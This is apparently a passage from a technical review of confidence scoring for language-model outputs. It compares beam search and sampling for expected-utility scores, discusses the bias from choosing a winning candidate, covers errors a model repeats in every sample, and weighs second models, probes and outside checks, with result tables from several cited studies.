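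A correct condition needs a lower limit on the variance. If outputs on and off the list have different average dissimilarities, that difference alone produces a variance of at least m(1 − m) · (D_in − D_out)². Putting this into the comparison cancels the unknown gap and leaves

m > M/(M + 1)

This threshold is 0.909 for ten outputs and 0.976 for forty. In other words, beam search is guaranteed to do better if, on average, fewer than about one in M samples would fall outside the list.

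Most questions fail even the looser condition. Base Gemma's ten beams together held more than 0.842 of the probability on 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The share was about 41% for answers of up to two tokens and about 2% for answers of six tokens or more. These shares would be no higher at the 0.909 threshold.

Beam search can be more accurate below the threshold if the outputs it leaves out resemble the ones it keeps. In the Ferrier example, 0.36 of the probability is outside the list. If the dissimilarities had a standard deviation of 0.4, an estimate from ten samples would have a typical error of 0.126. The beam estimate would have a smaller error if D_in and D_out differed by less than 0.35. Beam search could therefore be more accurate on many more questions than the 22.7%, but only experiments can show how often it is.

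### Results on short answers

The experiments used the six models and six sets of questions from the earlier comparison with likelihood. The table shows the average PRR with ten weighted beams and how much it changed relative to ten samples. The product again uses −log p.

| Model | Consistency, beams | Change from samples | Product, beams | Change from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.543 | +0.038 | 0.521 | +0.016 |
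| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.417 | +0.038 | 0.426 | +0.022 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.650 | +0.020 | 0.615 | +0.028 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 0.252 | +0.046 | 0.345 | +0.031 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.478 | +0.001 | 0.473 | +0.012 |
| Qwen 3 8B, tuned | 0.355 | +0.028 | 0.347 | +0.013 |

Most of these changes are about as large as the error margins or smaller, so no single row proves much. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence, since beams improved the consistency score in 28 of the 36 pairs of models and question sets.

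Some of the eight exceptions are large. For tuned Gemma, switching to beams lowered the PRR from 0.549 to 0.413 on TriviaQA and from 0.415 to 0.321 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. Its average still rose with beams because of the other four sets, where the sampled score had been close to useless. All three base models also did slightly worse with beams on HotpotQA. An owner who plans to use beams should therefore test them on their own model and type of question.

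The advantage of beams depended on answer length, as the duplicates would suggest. Fadeeva and colleagues divided the TriviaQA and CoQA questions into five groups by the length of base Gemma's answer. Beams were clearly better for short answers, but the advantage had almost disappeared at about seven tokens.

Beam search also needed fewer outputs than sampling. On TriviaQA, its PRR levelled off at about five beams, while the PRR of the sampled score was still lower at 15 samples, though improving slowly. On multiple-choice science questions, two beams were enough. One beam is useless because the list then contains only the greedy answer, so agreement is always perfect.

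The weights seem to matter less than the distinct outputs. On 500-question subsets of TriviaQA and CoQA, with base Gemma and base Llama, the average PRR over the four model-dataset pairs was 0.614 with weighted beams, 0.610 with unweighted beams and 0.559 with samples. Weighting helped on CoQA but lowered Llama's PRR on TriviaQA from 0.668 to 0.623. The likelihood in the weights cannot explain most of the gain over samples, since unweighted beams improved on them almost as much.

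On the same subsets, changing the temperature used to sample the ten outputs did not close the gap. Neither did generating them with diverse beam search, which penalises groups of beams for repeating one another.

A hybrid method addresses the mathematical weakness more directly. It takes the first few outputs from beam search and gives each its actual probability. It then samples the rest, excluding strings already on the list, and divides the leftover probability equally among these samples. The estimate includes outputs that beam search would miss. With eight beams and two samples, the average PRR was 0.613, practically the same as with ten beams. Some mixtures did better on individual data sets, but no mixture was reliably best. The hybrid has more to correct when outputs are long, but these tests did not cover long outputs.

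### Why translation gave the opposite result

Daheim and colleagues tested abstention only on translations, and Fadeeva and colleagues tested only short answers, so any explanation of why their results differ is an inference. The most likely one is that beam search describes a model's distribution well when there are few plausible outputs and badly when there are many.

A translated sentence is usually much longer than seven tokens, and even the 1,000 samples that Eikema and Aziz drew for each sentence covered on average less than a tenth of the probability. Forty beams would probably cover only a small share too. If they covered 8% of it, and the dissimilarities had a standard deviation of 0.2, the beams would be more accurate than 40 samples only if D_in and D_out differed by less than about 0.034.

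The most probable versions of a long sentence often differ only in a word or a punctuation mark. When they do, they agree closely with one another whether or not they convey the source sentence's meaning correctly.

The error can change the ranking because its size varies between inputs, partly for reasons unrelated to quality. Two translations that differ in one word share 80% of their words if they are five words long, and 97.5% if they are forty words long. A list of such near-copies would therefore give long sentences the highest expected utility, although long sentences are often harder to translate.

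The results of Daheim and colleagues fit this explanation. With one model, increasing the set from 20 to 40 outputs improved translations by 0.84 BLEU with sampling but only 0.17 with beam search. They suggest that beam search gained so little because its outputs lack diversity. These experiments measured translation quality, not abstention, but the cause may well be the same.

They also added up the utilities without weighting them by probability, which probably contributed little to the failure. On short answers, unweighted beams did about as well as weighted ones, and if all the beams nearly match, any weighting gives nearly the same high score.

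The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. Daheim and colleagues used a small translation model and chose the translation to return from the hypothesis set, so changing the set also changed the answer. Fadeeva and colleagues used general language models and scored the same greedy answers with both methods. A direct test would score one fixed set of translations with samples, with weighted beams and with unweighted beams.

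Candidates and stand-ins for the right answer can come from different sources. In *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, Cheng and Vlachos (2023) took candidate translations from beam search and compared them with separately sampled translations. This way, a system can get good candidates without treating beam search's near-copies as the model's full range of outputs. This looks like the safer design for long outputs, although they used it to choose translations and did not test abstention.

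### The returned output or the whole set

Once a program has compared the outputs, it can report the expected utility of the output it returns, which describes that output, or the average expected utility of all the outputs, which describes the input. In the earlier example of input A, the best output had an expected utility of 0.7375, and the average over the set was 0.644. If the program had returned the outlier, whose expected utility was 0.40, the average would still have been 0.644.

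Wang and Holmes match the score to the way the system answers, so they use the set average only for systems that return a random output. By the same reasoning, a system that returns a greedy answer should use that answer's score.

In the translation test by Daheim and colleagues, however, the average did slightly better, though they give no figures for the difference. They added the utilities instead of averaging them, but this doesn't change the ranking when every input has the same number of outputs.

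Vashurin and colleagues mostly found the opposite. They compared two scores that each multiply the model's own uncertainty by an average dissimilarity. One uses the returned output's average dissimilarity, and the other uses the average over all pairs of samples. Three models, seven data sets and three measures of the model's uncertainty give 63 comparisons for each way of choosing the output. The PRR columns below average the 21 results that use −log p, and the last column counts all 63.

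| Returned output | PRR, returned output's dissimilarity | PRR, whole-set average | Comparisons in which the whole set did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.471 | 0.459 | 8 of 63 |
| Most probable of several samples | 0.530 | 0.468 | 12 of 63 |
| Chosen by MBR decoding | 0.484 | 0.475 | 17 of 63 |

The whole-set average is worse in every row, but the difference is large only for the most probable sample, which can be quite unlike the other samples. On GSM8K, Falcon's most probable sample was right only 20.5% of the time, while its greedy answer was right 77.6% of the time. For the most probable sample, the product had a PRR of 0.498 with the returned output's own dissimilarity and 0.189 with the whole-set average. This is probably because the bad outputs disagreed with the other samples, which barely changes a set average. Mistral's French–English translations show a similar gap, with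 0.712 against 0.543.

MBR decoding, by contrast, returns the most typical output by design, so its score and the whole-set average tend to rise and fall together. The choice between them should therefore matter least for MBR outputs, and the whole-set average's wins are concentrated there. With these outputs, it won eight of nine comparisons on French–English translation and eight of nine on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but never by more than 0.007. It won only one of nine on German–English translation. With greedy outputs it won eight comparisons, six on MMLU and two on Llama's summaries, all by 0.004 or less.

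These results largely resolve the conflict with Daheim and colleagues, who also used MBR decoding for translation. The two numbers are nearly interchangeable for outputs chosen this way, so a slight advantage for the average on one data set is not surprising.

Vashurin and colleagues go further and say that the single-output score reliably beats whole-set scores, but their ablation supports this only when the scores are multiplied by likelihood. Fadeeva and colleagues tested the claim more directly by using each score alone on base Gemma's greedy answers. The single-output score had an average PRR of 0.630, compared with 0.469 for the set average, and was higher on all six question sets. With weighted beams, the figures were 0.650 and 0.467. Beam search therefore did not improve the set average's PRR, though it raised that of semantic entropy, which also scores the whole input, from 0.401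 to 0.472.

A system that returns a greedy or most probable output should therefore use that output's own score. The set average is better for questions about the input, such as whether to ask the user to clarify a request.

### Set size, noise and the bias from choosing a winner

A larger set makes the score more precise, but the number of utility calls grows as N², where N is the number of outputs. The standard error of a fixed candidate's expected utility is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the utility across the outputs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many outputs and sixteen times as many utility calls.

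The next table assumes that s is 0.2 and the errors are normally distributed. Its last column shows how often noise alone would reverse the order of two inputs whose true expected utilities are 0.70 and 0.65.

| Outputs | Utility calls | Standard error | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.063 | 29% |
| 40 | 1,600 | 0.032 | 13% |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.013 | 0.2% |

Sampling noise does less harm in choosing an output for one input, because an unlucky draw of samples tends to lower all the candidates' scores together. Abstention compares scores across inputs, each with its own samples, so a sample set large enough for MBR decoding may be too small for abstention.

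Using more samples as stand-ins for the right answer makes each candidate's score more precise, but adding candidates does not. Comparing ten candidates with 40 samples takes 400 utility calls, instead of 1,600 for 40 candidates, and each score is just as precise.

Extra candidates can even make the confidence score worse. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. To see why, consider the candidate that is truly the best. The highest estimate can never be below that candidate's own estimate, and it is above it whenever another candidate gets lucky. Averaged over many sets of samples, this gives

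E[highest estimate] ≥ highest true expected utility

If ten candidates are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, with a standard error of 0.063, the winning estimate is about 0.10 too high on average. With 40 candidates and the same number of samples, it is about 0.14 too high. In practice the errors are correlated, because candidates share samples and often resemble one another, so the bias will usually be smaller.

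The bias matters for abstention because it differs between inputs. When all the outputs are identical, there is no noise and no bias. The bias is largest when the outputs vary widely and many candidates are nearly tied, which is when the system should be most cautious. A set average avoids this bias because it doesn't require choosing a winner, and this may be partly why it did well for Daheim and colleagues.

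A more direct remedy is to choose the winner with one set of samples and score it with another. Scoring one candidate takes one utility call per new sample, so 40 new samples add 40 calls to the 1,600 already needed to choose the winner from a set of 40. The model also has to generate the new samples.

### Finding the winner without scoring every candidate

Cheng and Vlachos reduced the number of utility calls by dropping weak candidates early. Their program starts with up to 256 candidate translations and compares each with a few sampled translations, 8 when the utility is COMET. It then estimates whether each candidate could still score highest.

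The program does this with the bootstrap, which imitates new sets of samples by drawing from the existing ones with replacement. It draws 500 such sets and counts how often each candidate scores at least as well as the current leader. At a confidence level of 99%, it drops the candidates that do so in at most 1% of the sets. The bootstrap reuses utilities already computed, so it needs no further calls. The program then doubles the number of samples and repeats this until only one candidate remains or it has used 256 samples.

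On German–English translation with COMET, this reduced the average number of utility calls per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831, while the average COMET score stayed at 78.37. With chrF++, which measures shared character and word sequences, the number of calls fell less, to 9,542.

Pruning sometimes changed which translation was chosen, but not noticeably for the worse. In a separate check, the pruned and full methods chose the same translation for 85% of sentences. Bilingual readers gave 125 judgements on the remaining sentences. They preferred the full method's translation in 48 cases and the pruned method's in 42, and had no preference in 35.

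The saving in time was smaller. On 100 sentences, the time spent computing utilities fell from 193 seconds to 13, but the total fell only from 398 to 211 seconds because the program still had to generate the translations and convert them into numerical representations. Ordinary beam search took 27 seconds.

Cheng and Vlachos wanted to find the winner faster, and they did not test the winner's score as a guide to abstention. That score is likely to be less precise, because the program can stop as soon as one candidate remains. If it stops after 8 samples, and s is again 0.2, the score has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.013 after 256. A candidate that wins this early may also be ahead partly by chance, which adds to the upward bias.

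The precision also varies across inputs. On average, German–English translation used 200 samples per sentence at the 99% confidence level, and English–Estonian used 83 at 90%. A single threshold would then apply to some scores based on 256 samples and others based on 8 or 16. The set average is no better, because the program discards most candidates after comparing them with only a few samples.

An owner who wants both the saving and a usable confidence score can let the program choose the winner, then compare that translation with all the remaining samples. This takes at most 248 more utility calls, about 6% of the 3,831 that pruning already uses. Cheng and Vlachos's fastest version generates all 256 samples at the start, so this step would require no new translations.

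## When the model agrees with itself and is wrong

Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of expected utility under the model's distribution, but it cannot correct errors in that distribution. Confidence is still high when the model repeats the same mistake in every sample, and still low when its answers are good but varied. Both failures follow from the definition of the score, so the practical questions are how often they happen and what other evidence could detect them.

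### Ten identical mistakes and ten good answers

Suppose that a system draws ten answers to each of three requests and uses exact match as the utility.

| Request | Ten samples | Expected utility of each | Correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | "Sydney" every time | 1.00 | 0 |
| Name a river in France | Ten different French rivers | 0.10 | 10 |
| Name a river in Finland | Ten different Swedish rivers | 0.10 | 0 |

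The French and Swedish rivers all have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Any threshold low enough to release a French river also releases Sydney. If the model always outputs Sydney for Australia, drawing a thousand samples would not help, and neither would using likelihood, which would also be close to 1.

A better utility function can ignore some of the harmless variety. In the earlier example of a model that names Canberra and adds a random fact, comparing only the city was enough. The river example is harder, because a utility function that gives the Loire a full score when the Seine is the supposed right answer has to encode that both are in France. It would then be checking facts instead of comparing answers. A looser utility function that treats any two rivers as equivalent would give full confidence to the Swedish ones too.

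### The charge that these scores only cluster answers

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are clustering algorithms, which group similar items without labels. Semantic entropy does this explicitly. Scores based on a table of similarities do it implicitly, for instance by estimating how many distinct meanings the samples contain. They extend the argument to asking a model whether its own answer is true, because the model's hidden states formed separate groups for confident and doubtful cases. A clustering algorithm can measure how similar the answers in a group are, but not whether they are correct.

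MBR decoding fits this description well, since it returns the most central output of a set. But the lack of labels explains the failure better than clustering does. Chen and colleagues exempt token likelihood from their criticism of clustering, yet token likelihood also fails on the Sydney example. They accept that the problem affects any score not tied to external truth. They also exempt ensembles and classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong.

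Their second complaint is that the scores depend on arbitrary settings, such as the temperature and the number of samples, and that different scores disagree. Using Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, they compared the 10% of questions that each of three scores ranked as most uncertain. Their overlap figures imply that semantic entropy shared about 24% of its list with a graph-based score and 15% with the model's judgement of its own answer. Two random lists would share 10%. Such low overlap shows that the scores cannot all be good guides to error, but one of them still could be.

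A Bayesian might reply that a confidence score should measure belief, so if the model learned a falsehood from its training data, the fault is in the model. Chen and colleagues answer that a score that accurately measures confidence in a false answer is no safeguard. They add that researchers already treat these scores as predictors of truth whenever they evaluate them against correct answers. This answer is convincing for abstention, because wrong answers harm the model's owner and misreported beliefs do not. It does not refute Wang and Holmes, who call their measure subjective and propose testing it against obtained utility. The score's usefulness then depends on how often agreement and correctness occur together.

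Chen and colleagues also want tests that focus on the worst cases. One measure they propose is the share of errors a score catches while wrongly rejecting fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This measure suits a system that must answer nearly everything and so can reject only its most uncertain outputs. An owner who mainly fears confident mistakes needs to know what share of correct answers the system can still release while letting almost no errors through.

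### How often agreement tracks correctness

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested the link between similarity and correctness directly in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. Under each of their three hypotheses, a particular average similarity is higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones. The last column of the table applies the hypotheses to a case where eight of ten samples repeat one wrong answer and the other two give the right one.

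| Hypothesis | Correct outputs, compared with | Incorrect outputs, compared with | Eight wrong, two right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-correct | Other correct outputs | Correct outputs | 1.00 against 0: holds |
| Sim-separate | Other correct outputs | Other incorrect outputs | 1.00 against 1.00: fails |
| Sim-any | All other outputs | All other outputs | 0.11 against 0.78: fails |

A running system can use only sim-any, because the other two require knowing which outputs are correct. The average in sim-any is expected utility, excluding the comparison of an output with itself. Sim-correct can hold even when most samples share a mistake, so evidence for it does not justify trusting agreement among samples.

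The tests covered three sets of questions, two of news articles to summarise, and three of requests to translate into SQL, a language for querying databases. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues drew 30 samples per input at six temperatures and mostly measured similarity by shared words. All three differences were positive on all eight data sets, for both models they tried on each task. The difference was largest for sim-correct. The hypotheses held least strongly for summaries, perhaps because good summaries vary more, a milder form of the French-river problem.

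Those results pool a whole data set, but a model must decide whether to abstain on each input. The team therefore split the data into smaller random groups and ran a one-sided t-test at the 5% level on each group. For sim-any, at least 60% of groups passed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with about five questions per group. On Spider, one of the SQL sets, at least 80% passed with about four requests per group.

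Testing one input at a time would miss the worst errors, because such a test needs both correct and incorrect samples. The Sydney question could therefore never count against the hypothesis. It does count when many inputs are tested together, but an average can hide it. Suppose that correct outputs have an average similarity of 0.60, while four fifths of the incorrect ones have 0.10 and the rest have 1.00. The incorrect average is 0.28, so the hypothesis passes easily even though a fifth of the errors have perfect similarity.

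As a confidence score, average similarity had a higher AUROC than average token log-probability on all three datasets: 0.82 against 0.75 on CoQA, 0.80 against 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.74 against 0.62 on Spider. The Spider result is the most convincing because an SQL query counted as correct if it returned the same data as the reference query, whereas answers on CoQA and TriviaQA counted as correct if they shared enough wording with the reference. Judging answers by wording could favour a score that also counts shared words.

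The results are less encouraging on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course drew from three GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement was the share of 50 samples that gave the most common answer. Its rank correlation with correctness was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but only weak to moderate, from 0.20 to 0.59.

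GPT-4.1, the largest model, had the highest agreement on GPQA, but using agreement to decide when to abstain would have helped it least. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so rejecting everything below 80% agreement would have raised accuracy by only about four percentage points. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule would have raised accuracy from 58% to 72%. Ding acknowledges that some of the apparent errors may be faults in the answer key.

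Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Samples drawn with one fixed order can therefore agree on a letter for reasons unrelated to the content of that option. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this false agreement without requiring more samples.

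### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors like the Sydney one from other errors. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer all have the same wrong meaning. They counted these errors on SciQ and TriviaQA for Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger.

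They then measured how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. One method is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to recognise errors from a model's hidden states. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors repeated in every sample | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
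| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The figure for semantic entropy is low almost by definition, since these are errors whose samples all have the same meaning. Expected utility would fail for the same reason. The drop in the other rows is more informative. Token probability, which needs no samples, is barely better than chance on these errors, so likelihood is a poor backup for measures of agreement between samples.

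### Uncertainty that more information would remove

The opposite failure, low confidence in varied but good answers, calls for a different distinction. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if it would not. Wang and Holmes measure the removable part as a difference between two minimum Bayes risks:

reducible risk = lowest risk now − average lowest risk after the extra information

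Suppose a model gives two translations of a word a probability of 0.5 each. The total zero-one risk is then 0.5, regardless of how much of it is reducible. If a few example translations would settle which word is right, they would reduce the risk to 0, so all of it is reducible. If both words are in common use and the reference translator picked one arbitrarily, the risk would stay at 0.5 even with more examples, so none of it is reducible.

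The system does not have the extra information when it must decide, so Wang and Holmes have the model generate some. Another language model writes four paraphrases of the source sentence, the translation model translates them, and the program adds these pairs to the prompt. The program does this five times, drawing eight translations of the original sentence each time. Suppose translation A has a loss of 0.2 and B a loss of 0.6 under one set of generated examples, and the losses are reversed under another. Either translation used for both sets has an average loss of 0.4. Choosing the better translation for each set reduces the average to 0.2, so half of the risk is reducible.

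They used this score to choose which sentences to translate with a longer, more expensive prompt. The task was to translate 500 English sentences into Kurdish and 500 into Tamil. The ordinary prompt contained 4 example translations and the longer one contained 128. The utility was chrF, which measures shared character sequences. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choosing sentences by reducible risk gave better translations than choosing at random, for both languages. Choosing by total risk was not always better than random, since extra examples cannot help with a sentence whose risk is high only because it has many good translations.

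Reducible risk also outperformed total risk in more than 75% of resampled test sets for five of the six combinations of model and language, all except Gemini 1.5 Pro on Kurdish. This threshold is lower than the usual 95%, so the result is only suggestive evidence that reducible risk is the better score. Both scores helped Gemini less than the GPT models, and Gemini's expected utility was also much worse calibrated.

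The right score therefore depends on what happens after the system declines. If the user gets no answer, the right score is total risk. If the input goes to a better-informed source, the benefit of declining depends on how much that source can improve the answer, so u₀, the utility of declining, varies by input.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also move. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider the traditional split too limited for agents that talk with users. An ambiguous request, for example, stops being ambiguous once the user explains it. Wang and Holmes's formula can cover this case, because the extra information in the formula can be the user's reply to a clarifying question.

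Reducible risk does not help detect the Sydney error. The same model invents the examples, so they will probably not change a wrong answer that it gives every time, and in that case both risks are zero.

### Claiming only a ranking

One can defend expected utility more modestly by claiming only that it ranks answers correctly, without claiming that its values are accurate. Uniform overconfidence is then not a problem, because a threshold chosen from labelled data does not need accurate values.

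Expected Bayes risk ranks repeated errors alongside the best answers. Suppose all ten samples agree on 200 of 1,000 inputs, and 30 of those answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that still answers any inputs then has an error rate of 15%. Unless answers with less agreement are more accurate, no threshold can reach a target of 5%, and a method that guarantees this target will have to abstain on every input.

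The defence works better when valid answers vary if each kind of request has its own threshold, but the French and Swedish river examples would still get the same score.

### Asking models with different training

A second model can expose a mistake that the first always makes, but only if it doesn't share that mistake. Averaging over plausible weights does not help when the training data contains a falsehood, because every model that fits the data well tends to repeat it. Models from different developers may have learned from much of the same public text, so they can share falsehoods too.

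The evidence for shared errors is strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another, at least roughly double the baseline. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. In a small test by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14. Ding suggests shared training biases, common misconceptions or flawed questions as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

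Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors of Llama-3.1-70B. This seems to conflict with the 42% and 60%, but those figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% is calculated over a set that includes questions the larger model answered correctly. A second model can therefore catch many repeated errors, mostly by answering those questions correctly.

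Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, make the trade-off exact for models that judge whether claims are true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that two models each accept 10% of false claims and that their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They then share errors on 4.2% of false claims. Replacing one model with a partner whose correlation is 0.26 lowers this to 3.3% if the new partner also accepts 10% of false claims, but raises it to 4.3% if the new partner accepts 15%.

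Their measurements of 15 models from five families show the same thing. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading the models' hidden states, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Tan and colleagues found something similar when they used a second model to check Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ. A probe on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B had an AUROC of 0.87, the same as one on Llama-3.1-70B, while a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama reached only 0.81. An owner should therefore prioritize accuracy over difference when choosing a second model.

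A second model that generates its own answers worsens the problem of valid variety, because it adds more rivers to the list. Tan and colleagues avoid this by having the second model read the first model's answer, so the two models don't need to produce the same wording.

### Adding a trained probe or an outside check

A probe can separate answers with the same agreement score, because it is trained on answers that someone has checked. The probe used by Phillips and colleagues predicts whether an answer will be correct from the model's hidden state just before the answer begins. A second small classifier combines this prediction with semantic entropy. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing a threshold and 15% for testing. The table shows results averaged over four models, and lower excess AURC is better.

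| Questions | AUROC, entropy alone | AUROC, with probe | Excess AURC, entropy alone | Excess AURC, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.839 | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.164 | 0.162 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.691 | 0.206 | 0.224 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, but much of the improvement is over weaker scores, such as likelihood per token. Compared with semantic entropy, the combination raised AUROC in only 5 of 12 pairs of model and question set and improved excess AURC in 7.

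The failure was worst for Qwen, whose answers often tied at zero entropy, and Qwen improved on all three sets, with AUROC on TriviaQA rising from 0.844 to 0.910. But for Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628, and the probe alone scored only 0.569. Phillips and colleagues trained the combining classifier on the same questions as the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the classifier may have given it too much weight.

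Tan and colleagues did not test expected utility, but it produces the same ties when every sample agrees. A probe should be able to separate those answers too, and an owner can check this on labelled data. That data should contain the kind of question the probe will be used on. In their tests, a probe's average AUROC on repeated errors fell from 0.81 to 0.75 when it was trained on the other question set.

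Chen and colleagues favour checks that don't rely on a language model. A program can run generated code, compare a mathematical result with a known answer, or look up each factual claim in a database. Such checks can correct both failures. A geographical database would reject Sydney and the Swedish rivers and accept all ten French ones, regardless of how much the samples agreed. For a translation or a summary, a database can check names, dates and other separate facts, but not whether the whole text conveys the source's meaning.
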